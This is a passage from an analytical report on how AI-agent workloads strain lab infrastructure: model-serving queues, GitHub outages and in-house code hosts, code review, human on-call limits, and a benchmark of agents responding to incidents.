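The mean wait is one service time at 50% utilisation, four at 80%, nine at 90% and 19 at 95%. A 19% increase in requests is enough to raise utilisation from 80% to 95%, which makes the mean wait nearly five times as long.

High server utilisation slows agents considerably because they make many calls in sequence. Suppose an agent makes 200 calls that would each take five seconds on an idle server. At 80% utilisation, each call takes 25 seconds including the wait, and the agent finishes in 83 minutes. At 95%, each call takes 100 seconds, and the same work takes more than five and a half hours.

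Real services have many servers, which makes waits much shorter than with one server. If ten servers share one queue, the mean wait is about 0.2 service times at 80% utilisation and 1.7 at 95%, roughly eight times as long. Inference servers also process many requests together, so a heavily loaded one may generate every answer more slowly instead of making new requests wait.

The formula also shows how a partial outage becomes a shortage. If a service runs at 80% utilisation and loses 16% of its servers, the rest have to run at about 95%. If it loses more than 20%, requests arrive faster than the remaining servers can handle them, and the queue grows until demand falls or the provider turns requests away.

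Providers control load with rate limits, which cap how much each customer may use in a given period. If demand reaches 110% of capacity and the provider wants to keep utilisation at 95%, it has to refuse about 14% of the work. Agents whose requests are refused wait and try again, so much of the queue moves to the customers' side, where the provider's uptime figures don't count it.

GPUs take months to obtain, whereas ordinary web services can add thousands of machines in minutes, according to the engineering blog tianpan.co (2026). The blog also reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promised standard API customers any particular availability in April 2026. Google's Vertex AI had a 99.5% target, and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI offered 99.9%.

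### Dividing the chips

A laboratory with its own chips can also move some from training or experiments to serving models. If the model service is at 95% utilisation, adding 5% more chips lowers that to about 90.5% and, in the one-server model, halves the mean wait from 19 service times to 9.5. If the laboratory uses as many chips for training as for serving, training slows by 5%. Each further transfer shortens the wait by less, and the next 5% saves only about three more service times.

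The laboratory can also put its own agents at the front of the queue. Suppose they use 20% of the servers' capacity and customers use 75%, so that utilisation is again 95%. If internal requests can interrupt customers' requests, internal agents wait only for one another. Their average wait falls from 19 service times to 0.25, while the customers' average delay rises from 19 to 24. Research could then continue almost undisturbed during a shortage, but customers would get slower service and the laboratory might lose revenue.

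It might instead favour paying customers and ration its own staff. Anthropic doesn't seem to have rationed Palcuie's team, because he says in his talk that "we have unlimited tokens". But even without a quota, a request can still wait behind others when the servers are full.

OpenAI has shifted its research chips towards agents on a large scale. The agents' share of its research compute grew 100-fold in six months, so it must have been 1% or less at the start. Those chips could have run experiments instead, so OpenAI presumably expected the extra AI labour to be worth more than the experiments it gave up.

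## Code hosting, testing and review under agent workloads

More agents write more code, and each change has to pass through shared systems before anyone else can use it. Anthropic (2026) writes that coding no longer limits its research and that the bottleneck is now the infrastructure for storing, building and testing code. The company merged an average of about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026. By early September it was merging about 17,000 a day, seven times as many, and it merged over 30,000 on its busiest day that month, according to a company chart reproduced in Willison's (2026) blog post *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*.

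### From commit to merge

Suppose an agent has written a filter for training data and wants to add it to the laboratory's shared code. The shared code sits in a repository managed by Git, the standard program for recording changes to software. Many companies keep nearly all their code in one repository, called a monorepo. The agent saves its work as a commit and pushes it to the code host on a branch, a separate version of the code that doesn't affect anyone else's work.

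GitHub, the largest code host, stores copies of each repository on several servers and accepts a push only if a majority of them confirm it, according to *git at any scale*, a 2026 post by Vicent Martí of the coding-tool company Cursor. This protects the code if a server fails, but each push makes work for every server that holds a copy.

The agent then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its branch into the main version. GitHub checks for conflicts with other people's changes and applies the repository's approval rules. GitHub's Actions service uses test machines called runners to download the code, build it and run the tests. A person or a program reviews the change before it is merged.

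GitHub (2026) lists 12 systems that one pull request can touch: Git storage, conflict checks, branch rules, Actions, search, notifications, permissions, automatic messages to other programs, APIs, background jobs, caches and databases. If a change needed all 12, and each was up 99.9% of the time and failed independently, changes would be blocked for nearly nine hours a month. Agents can work without some of these systems. When GitHub's search system failed on 27 April 2026, pull requests disappeared from its web pages, but Git and the APIs kept working.

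Anthropic's test systems check out the code about 25 million times a day, which is more than 800 times per merged change even on a day with 30,000 merges. A compressed copy of the code is over 25 gigabytes, so downloading a full copy for each checkout would create more than 600 petabytes of traffic a day.

Merging also gets harder at this pace. Two changes can each pass the tests alone and still break the code together, so a merge queue tests each change on top of those ahead of it. If the tests take 30 minutes and the queue handles one change at a time, it can merge 48 a day. On its busiest day, Anthropic merged a change every three seconds. A queue can test changes in groups, but one bad change makes its whole group fail. If 1% of changes are bad, 18% of groups of 20 fail, and the queue has to split those groups up and retest them.

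On 23 April 2026, a bug in GitHub's merge queue made some merges silently undo earlier ones. It affected 2,092 pull requests in 658 repositories. According to Gergely in *The Pulse*, a software engineering newsletter, Git's history still held the missing code, but customers had to restore it by hand. A laboratory hit by such a bug could run experiments without a change it believed it had merged.

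### How a busy service tips over

Programs that retry failed requests can make an outage last much longer. On 17 August 2026, traffic to GitHub reached a new peak and a component in one data centre failed to scale up, which caused login failures across many services. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) gives the length of the outage as 7 hours and 47 minutes. The newsletter Main Branch reports that most services had recovered by 16:36 UTC, but the service that issues login tokens for Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, didn't fully recover until 21:02. A bug in the VS Code editor turned each failed token request into many more, and traffic rose from 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000.

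GitHub is adding retry budgets, which cap retries at a fixed share of normal traffic. With a 10% budget, a failing service would receive at most 1.1 times its usual requests instead of ten times. GitHub is also varying the timeouts so that fewer programs time out and retry at the same moment.

Calls that fail slowly pile up while they wait. On 5 October 2026, part of the network failed between one cloud region and the databases that GitHub uses to assign test jobs. *GitHub outage, 5 Oct 2026, explained* (Network Incidents, 2026) describes how the affected calls waited for a timeout instead of failing at once. For example, a service that receives 1,000 calls a second and answers each in 0.05 seconds holds 50 at a time. If one call in ten waits 30 seconds, it holds about 3,000. GitHub's service ran out of memory, and the healthy region that took over its jobs became overloaded too. For about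 90 minutes, most jobs on GitHub's runners didn't start within five minutes, but customers who ran their own test machines were not affected.

Cache misses caused GitHub's service failures on 9 February. GitHub explained a month later that it had cut the lifetime of cached user settings from 12 hours to two so that a new AI model would reach customers sooner, which meant each entry had to be refreshed six times as often. The change caused no problems when GitHub made it on a Saturday, when traffic was low. On Monday, traffic returned to its normal peak, GitHub released another model, and many users updated two popular apps whose new versions accidentally made more than ten times as many read requests. The combined load overwhelmed the database, and because it also held login data, services unrelated to AI models failed too. Engineers quickly identified the shorter cache lifetime as one cause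 but took much longer to find out why reads kept rising.

Most of these events would have been harmless with more spare capacity. On 6 August, a routine update to an Actions service briefly took some of its programs offline, and the traffic that moved to other sites overloaded them. GitHub rolled the update back and found that the changes in it hadn't caused the failure. The incident lasted nearly 11 hours, partly because a bug kept test machines retrying cancelled jobs while other jobs waited.

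### GitHub's growth and its incidents

In October 2025, GitHub started a plan to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026, it had concluded that it needed to design for thirty times its current scale, because coding agent use had accelerated sharply since December.

Commits on GitHub rose from 1.4 billion a month in April to 2.9 billion in August. Anthropic puts the total for all of 2025 at roughly one billion. Merged pull requests grew much less between April and August, from about 90 million a month to 130 million, so GitHub is storing more commits for each merged change. Commits also overstate the growth in GitHub's total load, which increased about 3.5 times over the two years to spring 2026, according to data Gergely obtained from the company.

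GitHub counted four incidents in October 2025 (GitHub, 2025) and six in February 2026. Its later reports list nine in May, six in June, eight in July and five in August. Oleksy counted two in September (*GitHub availability report*, 2026) and eight in October, the latest month available. The counts show no clear trend, and they are incomplete. In late April, a third-party tracker cited by Gergely showed that some part of GitHub had been down for about 14% of the previous 90 days.

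The table groups the 28 incidents in GitHub's reports for May to August 2026 by main cause, with the total of the durations GitHub gives.

| Main cause | May | June | July | August | Total duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Load or lack of capacity | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 41 hours |
| Faulty changes, settings or maintenance | 5 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 29 hours |
| Failure at an outside supplier | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 18 hours |

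Some of these incidents had more than one cause. On 4 May, for instance, engineers were restructuring a large database table, which went smoothly for hours until the weekly traffic peak. The incident table lists this under load. It also lists a 6 May incident there, because GitHub ran out of ID numbers for review comments.

Half of the incidents came from changes and mistakes of the kind any software company makes, such as an expired security certificate. On 26 May, an automated system for reviewing accounts suspended the account that Actions uses, and no new test runs could start for over an hour and a half. Two of the May incidents came from work to clean up after earlier ones. But the load failures lasted more than twice as long on average, at 4.6 hours against 2.1. A team can undo a bad setting within minutes of finding it, whereas an overloaded system has to work through its backlog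 while new requests keep arriving.

The 28 incidents lasted 88 hours in total, or 3% of the four months. That partly overstates the loss to a research team, because most incidents were partial, several affected only Copilot, and experiments already running don't need the code host. But the figure leaves out minor disruptions, and even short ones can waste a lot of time if they keep interrupting people. Mitchell Hashimoto, a well-known programmer, kept a diary of the days when GitHub outages hurt his work, and in April he marked nearly every day. At the end of the month he announced that he would move his main project off GitHub.

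### The move to Azure

While its traffic was growing, GitHub was also moving from its own data centres to Azure, the cloud service of its parent company, Microsoft. The move isn't given as the cause in any of the 28 write-ups. The clearest failure it did cause was on 21 May, and the write-ups don't cover it. GitHub found the new environment too unstable to take more traffic and stopped shifting traffic there for about four weeks.

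The two large August outages give conflicting evidence on whether moving to Azure makes GitHub more reliable. On 6 August, a service ran out of capacity partly because it was still in GitHub's old data centres. But the 17 August outage began in Central US, the Azure region GitHub is moving to. Adding machines doesn't help if the software in front of them doesn't scale up. Renting from a cloud provider also exposes GitHub to the provider's own faults, as the network failure on 5 October showed.

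Load therefore explains more of the lost time than the move does, but the load may have been manageable. Gergely points out that rival hosts such as GitLab and Bitbucket presumably saw similar growth and went down less. By mid-2025, Google was already preparing for ten times as much code, months before GitHub began to prepare. On this view GitHub planned badly, though its databases and code were also more than ten years old and hard to expand quickly.

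### Laboratories build their own code hosts

The Information reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had begun developing an alternative to GitHub after its engineers, like other customers, experienced more outages. Two people at large customers said the outages had stopped engineers from changing code or working on it together for a few minutes to a few hours.

On 2 November, OpenAI (2026) described Pando, a system that stores code for the company's monorepo and still works with ordinary Git commands. InfoQ's *OpenAI Scales Git for Coding Agents with Pando* (2026) reports that the median push takes nearly 80% less time than before. Pando coordinates updates to each branch independently, so agents working on different branches don't delay each other, and it reuses stored bundles of data when many machines download the same code. *GitHub不堪重负！OpenAI收购替代品，A社原地自研，马斯克也要搞* (听雨, 2026), from the Chinese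 outlet QbitAI, reports that Pando has handled real traffic since April and that OpenAI has agreed to buy Pierre, a code-storage company, to offer similar services to Codex users, though the deal hasn't closed.

Anthropic replaced Git with a new system, Scion. A team of seven built it, and the company moved its whole monorepo there within five months. That is about three person-years of work, plus the cost of running the team's agents. In *Anthropic's Scion*, Newman (2026) calls it a four-year project. *An outsider's perspective on Scion and Mononoke*, by typesanitizer, links to claims that Scion borrows heavily from Meta's system, so the team may have had a head start on the design.

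Three person-years is a small effort for a large laboratory. If 1,000 engineers each lose an hour a week to a poor code host, the laboratory loses about 25 person-years of work a year, so a replacement that prevents even an eighth of that loss saves as much work in its first year as it took to build. Agents' idle time adds to the loss. Two leading laboratories made this effort, which suggests that code hosting was holding them back, but the small amount of work involved suggests that it needn't do so for long.

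A laboratory that builds its own host also has to keep it running. Git gives every machine a full copy of the history, so engineers can keep committing during an outage. InfoQ's *How Anthropic Redesigned Source Control for AI-Driven Development* (2026) notes that Scion gives up this independence in exchange for smaller local copies and shared servers. An outage of those servers would stop more work than an outage of a Git host. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on speed and volume, but these don't show whether their systems fail less often than GitHub.

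### Who reviews the code

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent in early 2025. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative, because its tracking misses some of Claude's code and the remainder includes files that no human wrote either. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar share for his company in April, but he included code that models had only co-written.

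The eightfold rise in code per engineer is measured in lines merged per day, from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines measure quantity. But quantity matters for reviewers, because someone who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need a full working day to read eight times as much.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that human review had become a bottleneck, citing Amdahl's law. The later growth in merges would have made full human review impossible. If each change took ten minutes to check, 2,500 changes a day would need about 50 full-time reviewers, and 17,000 would need about 350.

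Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed code change before it merges. To test this, Anthropic examined past incidents on claude.ai and found that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. That is a useful gain, because those bugs had got past highly skilled engineers. But the test covered only known failures, and Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms the reviewer raises. Catching a third of the bugs also wouldn't prevent a third of all incidents, because many incidents, including most of GitHub's in August, don't start with a bug in a new change.

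Catching a third of serious bugs also falls well short of what the growth in changes requires. If the number of changes rises sevenfold and each is as likely as before to contain a serious bug, a reviewer with that catch rate still lets through nearly five times as many bugs as before. Keeping the number constant would take a catch rate of 86%. A lower rate would be enough if the code improved. Anthropic rates Claude's code about equal to its engineers' and expects it to be better than theirs within the year.

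Automated code review can also fail. On 4 June, Copilot's code reviewer automatically installed an incompatible new version of a component, and about 36,800 review requests failed in an hour and a half. During such an outage, a laboratory that requires automated approval would have to stop merging changes or merge them unchecked.

Human reviewers can also concentrate on the riskiest changes. *Former GitHub CEO launches rival platform built for AI coding agents* (Bishop, 2026) describes a product from the start-up Entire in which agents score each change, so developers can merge without reading every line. How well this works depends on whether the agents give low scores to the changes that would cause problems.

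### Capacity against growing demand

By August 2026, GitHub had added more than three million processor cores, and its old data centres held as much new hardware as their power supply allowed. Further growth depended on moving to Azure, which took longer than planned. In March, GitHub expected to serve half its traffic from Azure by July, but the share for its main application first stayed above half on 28 July, counting only requests that read data. Requests that write data are harder to move, and GitHub switched its first production database to Azure in August. It hopes to have the main site out of its own data centres by the end of 2026, about 14 months after the move began.

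Demand keeps growing during a migration. If it doubles every d months and the migration takes m months, the new system needs 2^(m/d) times the original capacity when it is ready. By Gergely's figures, GitHub's load had been doubling about every 13 months, so a system that took 14 months to migrate to would need roughly twice the original capacity. Commits have recently doubled in about four months. At that rate, the same system would need about 11 times the original capacity, and a tenfold increase would be too small by the time the migration was complete. A thirtyfold increase would be enough until about 20 months after the migration began.

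Short-term fixes last even less time. After the August outages, GitHub moved a third of Actions jobs off a crowded cluster, which cut peak processor use in its cache from 98% to 80%. GitHub estimated that this would provide enough capacity for three more months. If the load on the cache doubled every four months, as commits did, peak use would return to 98% in about five weeks.

Anthropic moved faster, but its experience suggests that extra capacity fills up quickly. The company calls the demand for merging code "practically infinite" and reports that removing each bottleneck immediately leads to more code. Its systems could therefore be close to full most of the time, however large they are, and a routine update could overload them, as one did GitHub's on 6 August.

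One alternative is to ration computing capacity. GitHub has begun testing software that drops low-priority database queries when the system is under stress. A laboratory could similarly prioritize its agents' changes, testing a fix for a crashing training job immediately and delaying tests of speculative clean-ups until demand falls.

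## The limits of human on-call work

As test systems and code hosts get faster, more changes reach running services, and an engineer has to respond when one breaks something. A laboratory can't add responders as quickly as it adds test machines. According to Google's *On-Call*, most of the company's reliability teams expect new hires to need three to nine months before they can take a shift.

### How a rotation works

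In an on-call rotation, engineers take turns being available for alerts, called pages. A page usually goes first to a primary engineer, and many teams have a secondary who takes over if the primary misses it. The engineer judges how serious the problem is, limits the harm to users, often by undoing a recent change, and calls in other teams if necessary.

Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response times of five minutes for services that users depend on directly and 30 minutes for less urgent systems. An engineer with a five-minute limit has to stay within reach of a connected laptop for the whole shift, even if no page comes. The limit is tight because 99.99% availability allows only 13 minutes of downtime a quarter.

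Google puts the average work per incident at six hours. This includes finding the cause, repairing the damage, writing a postmortem (an account of what went wrong) and fixing the underlying bugs. An outage that lasts 20 minutes can therefore use up most of an engineer's working day. Google's engineers don't usually do project work while on call. Google's *Dealing with Interrupts* describes how some teams assign less urgent tickets at random, which also interrupts people who aren't on call.

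Night pages interrupt sleep as well. Palcuie considers himself lucky because his London team hands over to the US West Coast at 6 p.m., so his earliest page comes at about 6 a.m. On a round-the-clock rotation of four people, an engineer might get pages at 3:00 and 4:30 a.m. and still have a meeting at 9:00. Stress can also lead to worse repairs. Google gives the example of an engineer who has traced three alerts in a week to an outside system and assumes the fourth has the same cause.

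### Google's limits on operational work

Google caps operational work at 50% of a reliability engineer's time. The rest goes to engineering projects, such as automation, that reduce future operational work. Engineers may spend at most 25% of their time on call. With two people on call each week, each engineer can serve one week in four, so a team at a single site needs at least eight people. Google prefers two sites in different time zones, with at least six people each, so that nobody has to work nights.

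The company also allows at most two incidents per 12-hour shift, since each takes about six hours. Most days should have none. A service that pages someone every day will exceed the limit as soon as something else breaks.

Google illustrates the danger with a hypothetical team that regularly gets five incidents a shift. Its engineers only have time to treat the symptoms, so they keep getting paged for the same bugs, and some leave for quieter teams. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* recommends passing the excess work to the developers until the load falls back to 50%, which also encourages them to build systems that need less attention. In an AI laboratory, some of those developers may be researchers, so an overloaded rotation would take time directly from research.

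Making one on-call rotation very large isn't a good solution, because Google wants each engineer on call at least once a quarter to stay in practice. With two people on call each week, a year has 104 weekly shifts, enough for 26 engineers at four shifts each. To use more engineers than that, a laboratory needs more teams, each of which has to learn its own services.

### A ceiling on the rate of change

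The daily work that changes create for responders is

responder hours = changes × share that cause an incident × hours per incident.

In January 2026, Anthropic merged about 1,000 changes on a typical weekday. If 1% of them caused an incident and each incident took four hours of work, incidents would take up 40 hours of work a day. By mid-July, the company was merging 6,000 to 8,000 changes. At 8,000, under the same assumptions, incidents would take up 320 hours, or the full eight-hour days of 40 people.

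The laboratory would need many more engineers on rotations. At two incidents a shift, ten incidents a day require five shifts, and 80 require 40. A two-site team of 12 covers two shifts a day, so the laboratory would go from three teams with 36 engineers to 20 teams with 240. It would struggle to hire fast enough. Anthropic's merges doubled roughly every ten weeks over that period, and at that rate the load would grow about two and a half times during a new engineer's three months of training.

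Rearranging the formula gives the ceiling:

maximum changes = available responder hours / (share that cause an incident × hours per incident).

With 40 hours available, a laboratory can handle 8,000 changes a day only if the failure rate multiplied by the hours of work per incident falls to an eighth of its original value. It could do this by halving the failure rate to 0.5% and cutting the work per incident to one hour.

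Anthropic's real failure rate per merge must be far below 1%. If 1% of the 30,401 merges on 9 September had each caused an incident, there would have been about 300 incidents that day, but Claude's status page listed only nine new incidents in the whole month. The comparison is rough, since many merges never reach customers and the page omits internal incidents. Still, incidents don't have to rise in step with changes. Daily merges more than doubled between mid-July and early September, while the monthly count of public incidents fell from 44 to nine.

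### When the error budget runs out first

Strict availability targets can stop releases while the engineers still have time to spare. A service with a 99.9% target can be down for about 40 minutes in four weeks. If 1% of changes cause an incident, and each incident uses two of those minutes, the service can take about 2,000 changes in four weeks, or 72 a day.

A two-site team that handles four incidents a day could cope with 400 changes a day. At that pace, the error budget would run out after five days, and a release freeze would then delay finished changes even though the on-call rotation wasn't overloaded.

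With a 99% target, the budget would allow 720 changes a day, and the engineers would become the limit. A laboratory could reasonably accept the looser target for an experimental cluster, but probably not for a model service that thousands of agents depend on.

Faster mitigation reduces downtime more than it reduces engineers' work. Google notes that redirecting traffic away from faulty servers can protect users within seconds, whereas a rollback may take minutes. Cutting the downtime per incident from two minutes to 20 seconds would raise the number of changes the budget allows from 72 a day to about 430, but engineers would still have to find and fix the bug afterwards.

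### Failure rates with AI-assisted coding

The best-known research on software failure rates comes from DORA, a Google programme that surveys software teams. DORA uses two measures of instability (RedMonk, 2025). The change failure rate is the share of deployments that fail, and the rework rate is the share that are unplanned and made in response to a problem in production.

DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals and collected over 100 hours of qualitative data for the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*. They conclude that AI amplifies the strengths of good organisations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones. Sev (2026) summarises findings in *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there*, including that AI adoption raised both throughput and instability and that working in small batches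 gave some protection.

A survey of this kind can show that AI use and instability are correlated, but it can't easily separate AI's effect from other differences between teams. It also provides little evidence about autonomous agents. In Coelho's *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (2026), the journalist Jennifer Riggins points out that 61% of developers in the 2025 survey had never interacted with an agent. There will be no 2026 edition to update the result, as Circei (2026) explains in *DORA Is Pausing the Survey*.

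DORA published a report in May 2026 on the financial return from AI. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026) gives its main figures on instability: incidents per pull request rose 242%, monthly incidents rose nearly 60%, and the change failure rate in DORA's model rose from 5% to 6%. The first two figures are hard to reconcile. If incidents rose 1.6-fold and incidents per pull request rose 3.4-fold in the same teams, the number of pull requests would have roughly halved, yet the same report links AI to higher output. The figures may come from different samples or different ways of averaging.

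A rise from 5% to 6% would matter much less than the growth in volume. The rise would add 20% to the responders' load, while eight times as many changes would multiply it by eight. Together, they would multiply it by 9.6.

Data from companies that sell development tools are mixed. DX, which measures engineering productivity, found in the second quarter of 2026 that many organisations' change failure rates were swinging three percentage points either side of a 4% benchmark. A team at 7% has seven times as many failures per change as one at 1%, so an average is a poor guide to any one laboratory. DX also found that engineers had become less confident in their changes, even though the code was easier to maintain.

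*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), from the newsletter of the testing company CircleCI, analyses more than 22 million automated test workflows from August 2026. Success rates on main branches had risen from a five-year low, and developers were repairing broken branches sooner. The data cover failures that tests caught, so the improvement doesn't prove that fewer bugs reached users. But it counts against the idea that AI-written code must keep getting less reliable.

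Companies can also prepare for more code changes. Spotify's monthly merges more than doubled with AI, and InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes how the company adapted its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity.

### Incidents in generative AI services

Services that run AI models may also need more work per incident. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined Microsoft's records of hundreds of thousands of incidents in generative AI services, and an equal number from other cloud services, from June 2020 to February 2024. They then classified the causes and fixes of a smaller set of severe AI incidents by hand. Microsoft withheld the exact counts.

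People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of other incidents. This is partly because a monitor can easily detect a server that returns errors, but not one that returns nonsense. False alarms made up 11.0% of reports from the AI services' monitors, compared with 3.8% for other services, and each can take an engineer away from other work.

AI incidents took an average of 1.12 time units to mitigate, about 72% longer than the 0.65 for other incidents. Microsoft didn't disclose the length of a unit. AI incidents took longer for every type of fix, but some of the difference may reflect how new the services were, since 45.9% of them were still in development or preview. Time to mitigate also doesn't measure hours of work, because minor incidents often sat unresolved for long periods.

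| How the severe AI incidents ended | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improvised steps | 22.4% | Blocking a user who evaded a size limit |
| Recovery without intervention | 19.7% | Automatic retries succeed |
| Rollback | 15.2% | Returning to an earlier inference program |
| Configuration fix | 13.0% | Raising a timeout |
| Infrastructure fix | 12.1% | Adding servers |
| Action by customers or partners | 10.0% | Rewriting a prompt |
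| Code fix | 7.6% | Filtering hidden characters out of prompts |

Bugs in code caused 21.5% of these incidents, nearly three times the share that engineers resolved by changing code. New code takes time to write and test, so they usually restored the service some other way first. The permanent fix may come later, as part of the follow-up work that Google includes in its six hours.

The study also shows that the responder-hours formula leaves out a lot of work. Infrastructure problems caused 27.2% of the severe incidents and customers' misuse of the service caused 14.1%, so around 40% would probably have happened even if Microsoft had changed nothing. The number of such incidents tends to grow with the number of machines and users. After GPT-4's release in March 2023, Microsoft's AI incidents rose to nearly ten times their earlier level.

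### Complexity and lost skills

Palcuie worries that cheaper software will create more on-call work. He cites a 2023 post by an OpenAI researcher known as roon, who applied the Jevons paradox to software. The paradox is that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption by lowering the cost of using it. If code gets cheap, companies will write far more of it, their systems will become more complex, and the extra failures could cancel out the benefit of better tools.

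Michelle Brush, who leads reliability teams at Google, makes a similar argument in her talk description in USENIX's *SREcon26 Americas Conference Program* (2026). She expects AI-written code to speed the growth of systems that nobody can fully understand and that behave almost randomly. Failures could grow faster than the code, because going from 10 services to 80 raises the number of pairs that might interact badly from 45 to 3,160. Most of those pairs never interact, so the real increase would be well below 70-fold.

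Cheap labour from agents could also help simplify systems, although Palcuie calls this "a big if". *RSI Is the New AGI* gives some evidence for it, describing more than 800 fixes that Anthropic shipped in April 2026, which cut a class of API errors 1,000-fold. Engineers estimated that this would have taken people four years without AI. But Claude's public incident count stayed at 36 or more a month until August, so removing many errors didn't quickly make the service dependable.

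Using agents for repairs changes which ones are worth making. In Google's example, a permanent fix takes 120 working hours and each page takes four, so the fix must prevent 30 pages to save as much time as it took. If agents do most of the work and an engineer spends only 12 hours on it, preventing three pages is enough to recover the engineer's time. Whether systems get simpler will depend partly on how much of the agents' time laboratories reserve for such repairs rather than for building something new.

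If agents take over routine incidents, engineers will have fewer chances to learn. Palcuie argues that senior responders are good at their jobs mainly because they have seen many failures. Junior engineers learn on easy incidents, and without that practice they may be unprepared when a model can't fix a serious one. He also worries that engineers will be less motivated to eliminate bugs that no longer wake them up.

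Google had a version of this problem before AI agents, and it warns that engineers who rarely deal with a live system can become overconfident or underconfident and may discover gaps in their knowledge only during an incident. On a 12-person team that handles four incidents a day, each engineer handles about 120 a year. If agents resolved 95% of them, each engineer would handle about six, and those would probably be the hardest.

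Google's teams stay in practice by role-playing recent incidents and taking part in an annual disaster exercise. A monthly two-hour session for a 12-person team would take 24 person-hours a month, much less than the 40 hours of incident work a day in the first example. The sessions could use incidents that agents had resolved.

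## How well AI agents handle incidents

Handling an incident involves detection (noticing a problem), diagnosis (finding the cause), repair, and prevention (making a repeat less likely). AI agents are now very good at collecting evidence and fairly good at diagnosis. They are less dependable at repairing live systems, and Anthropic and Google keep people in charge of the riskier repairs. Agents also help with prevention by reviewing code and fixing known bugs, but people still need to check the agents' written explanations of past incidents.

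Speeding up one stage of incident response can save no more than the time that stage takes. Suppose an incident takes five minutes to detect, 40 to diagnose and 15 to repair. An agent that diagnoses it in four minutes cuts the total from 60 minutes to 24. The same agent would hardly have shortened OpenAI's December 2024 outage, because the repair took up nearly all of that time.

### Sixty faults in an hour

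*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai et al., 2026) tested agents on a continuous stream of faults in live services. The test used two demonstration web shops and a train-ticket site, each made up of 11 to 41 services and kept under constant simulated traffic. A program injected about 60 faults over an hour, at a rising rate, and the agents then had half an hour with no new faults. About six faults were active at once on average, and up to 11 at the peak.

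The mix of faults is based on a study of serious incidents at a large cloud provider, where code bugs were the most common cause. Some faults are code changes that look reasonable and pass the service's tests. In one, a new price check reads only the whole-number part of a price, so the shop rejects anything that costs less than a dollar.

The agent gets no notice when a fault begins and has to work from alerts, many of which could have more than one cause. Every two minutes, the benchmark starts the agent with the full alert history and its own notes from earlier rounds. The agent then has 110 seconds to read logs, report incidents and change the system, for example by restarting a service, rolling back a release or deploying a patch.

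Each fault is worth up to one point. The agent earns a third for linking the fault's alerts to an incident, a third for naming the exact service and the code or setting responsible, and a third for fixing the fault while it is still active. It gets credit for a later stage only if it has passed the earlier ones. The final score is the average over all faults, multiplied by 100.

The researchers compared ten methods. One used fixed rules and no language model, and the other nine were each run with two models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. These are budget models, chosen to keep each run under $8. In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same family as Luna, as the most capable model it had deployed. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, also ran on the two budget models, so their scores are weak evidence of how they perform with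 their makers' best models.

| Method | Model | Linked to an incident | Located | Repaired | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep-agent | Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 41.3 |
| Runbook | None | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 |
| Keep-agent | GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.6% | 31.3% | 1.7% | 31.3 |
| ReAct | Kimi K2.5 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 25.4 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 20.4 |
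| Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 14.3 |

Keep-agent scored highest, with 41.3 out of 100. It groups alerts by fixed rules and calls the model once per round to diagnose faults and plan repairs. Runbook, which uses no model, came second and had the highest repair rate of any method. It restarts, rolls back or adds copies of a service depending on which alert fired. ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, linked more faults than Runbook but located far fewer.

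The scores come almost entirely from the first two stages, because agents took only three of more than 3,000 faults through all three stages across all methods and applications. An agent that linked and located every fault but repaired none would score 66.7.

When agents did act, they usually chose the right service but the wrong remedy. ReAct with Kimi K2.5 took 46 actions, 44 of them on faults it never repaired. In one run, Claude Code identified a service with a faulty release that needed a rollback. It first tried two configuration changes that did nothing and a patch that the benchmark's safety rules blocked. It started the rollback two minutes before the fault was scheduled to end, too late for the repair to take effect.

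Agents also spent more of their time reporting as faults accumulated. ReAct's incident reports rose from about four per round to 36, while the number of times it read logs or other data rose only from nine to 14.

Some of the agents may have made the service worse. Tian and colleagues compared the share of slow or failed requests under each agent with the share in a run where no agent intervened. The share was 50% higher with one method using Kimi K2.5. But it was 7% lower with an agent that never changed the system, so small differences in this measure are probably noise.

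### What the short time limits do to the scores

Sixty faults an hour is 360 times the rate that Google allows for its on-call engineers, which is two incidents per 12-hour shift. The benchmark also removes each fault after 4 to 12 minutes, so an engineer who took the five minutes that Google allows for responding to a page would miss some faults.

The time limits lower repair scores in particular. The median successful repair took between 7 and 13 minutes, depending on the method, so many faults would have ended before an agent at that speed could fix them. Code fixes are especially slow because the agent has to write a patch, then build and deploy a new version of the service. The agent also has to stop a long investigation every 110 seconds and resume from notes.

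Tian and colleagues also ran lighter tests in which each fault stayed until the end. ReAct with Kimi K2.5 repaired 50% of the faults when there were five and 18% when there were ten, compared with 0.6% in the full test. The lighter tests also used a different schedule and interval between rounds, so they don't isolate the effect of load. But they suggest that the near-zero repair rate in the full test is largely due to the pressure of that test.

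In the five-fault tests, the agent repaired half of the faults but completed all three stages for only 17% of them. A restart or rollback can fix a problem that the agent has misidentified. The benchmark also requires an exact match for the cause, so a correct diagnosis that is worded differently gets no credit.

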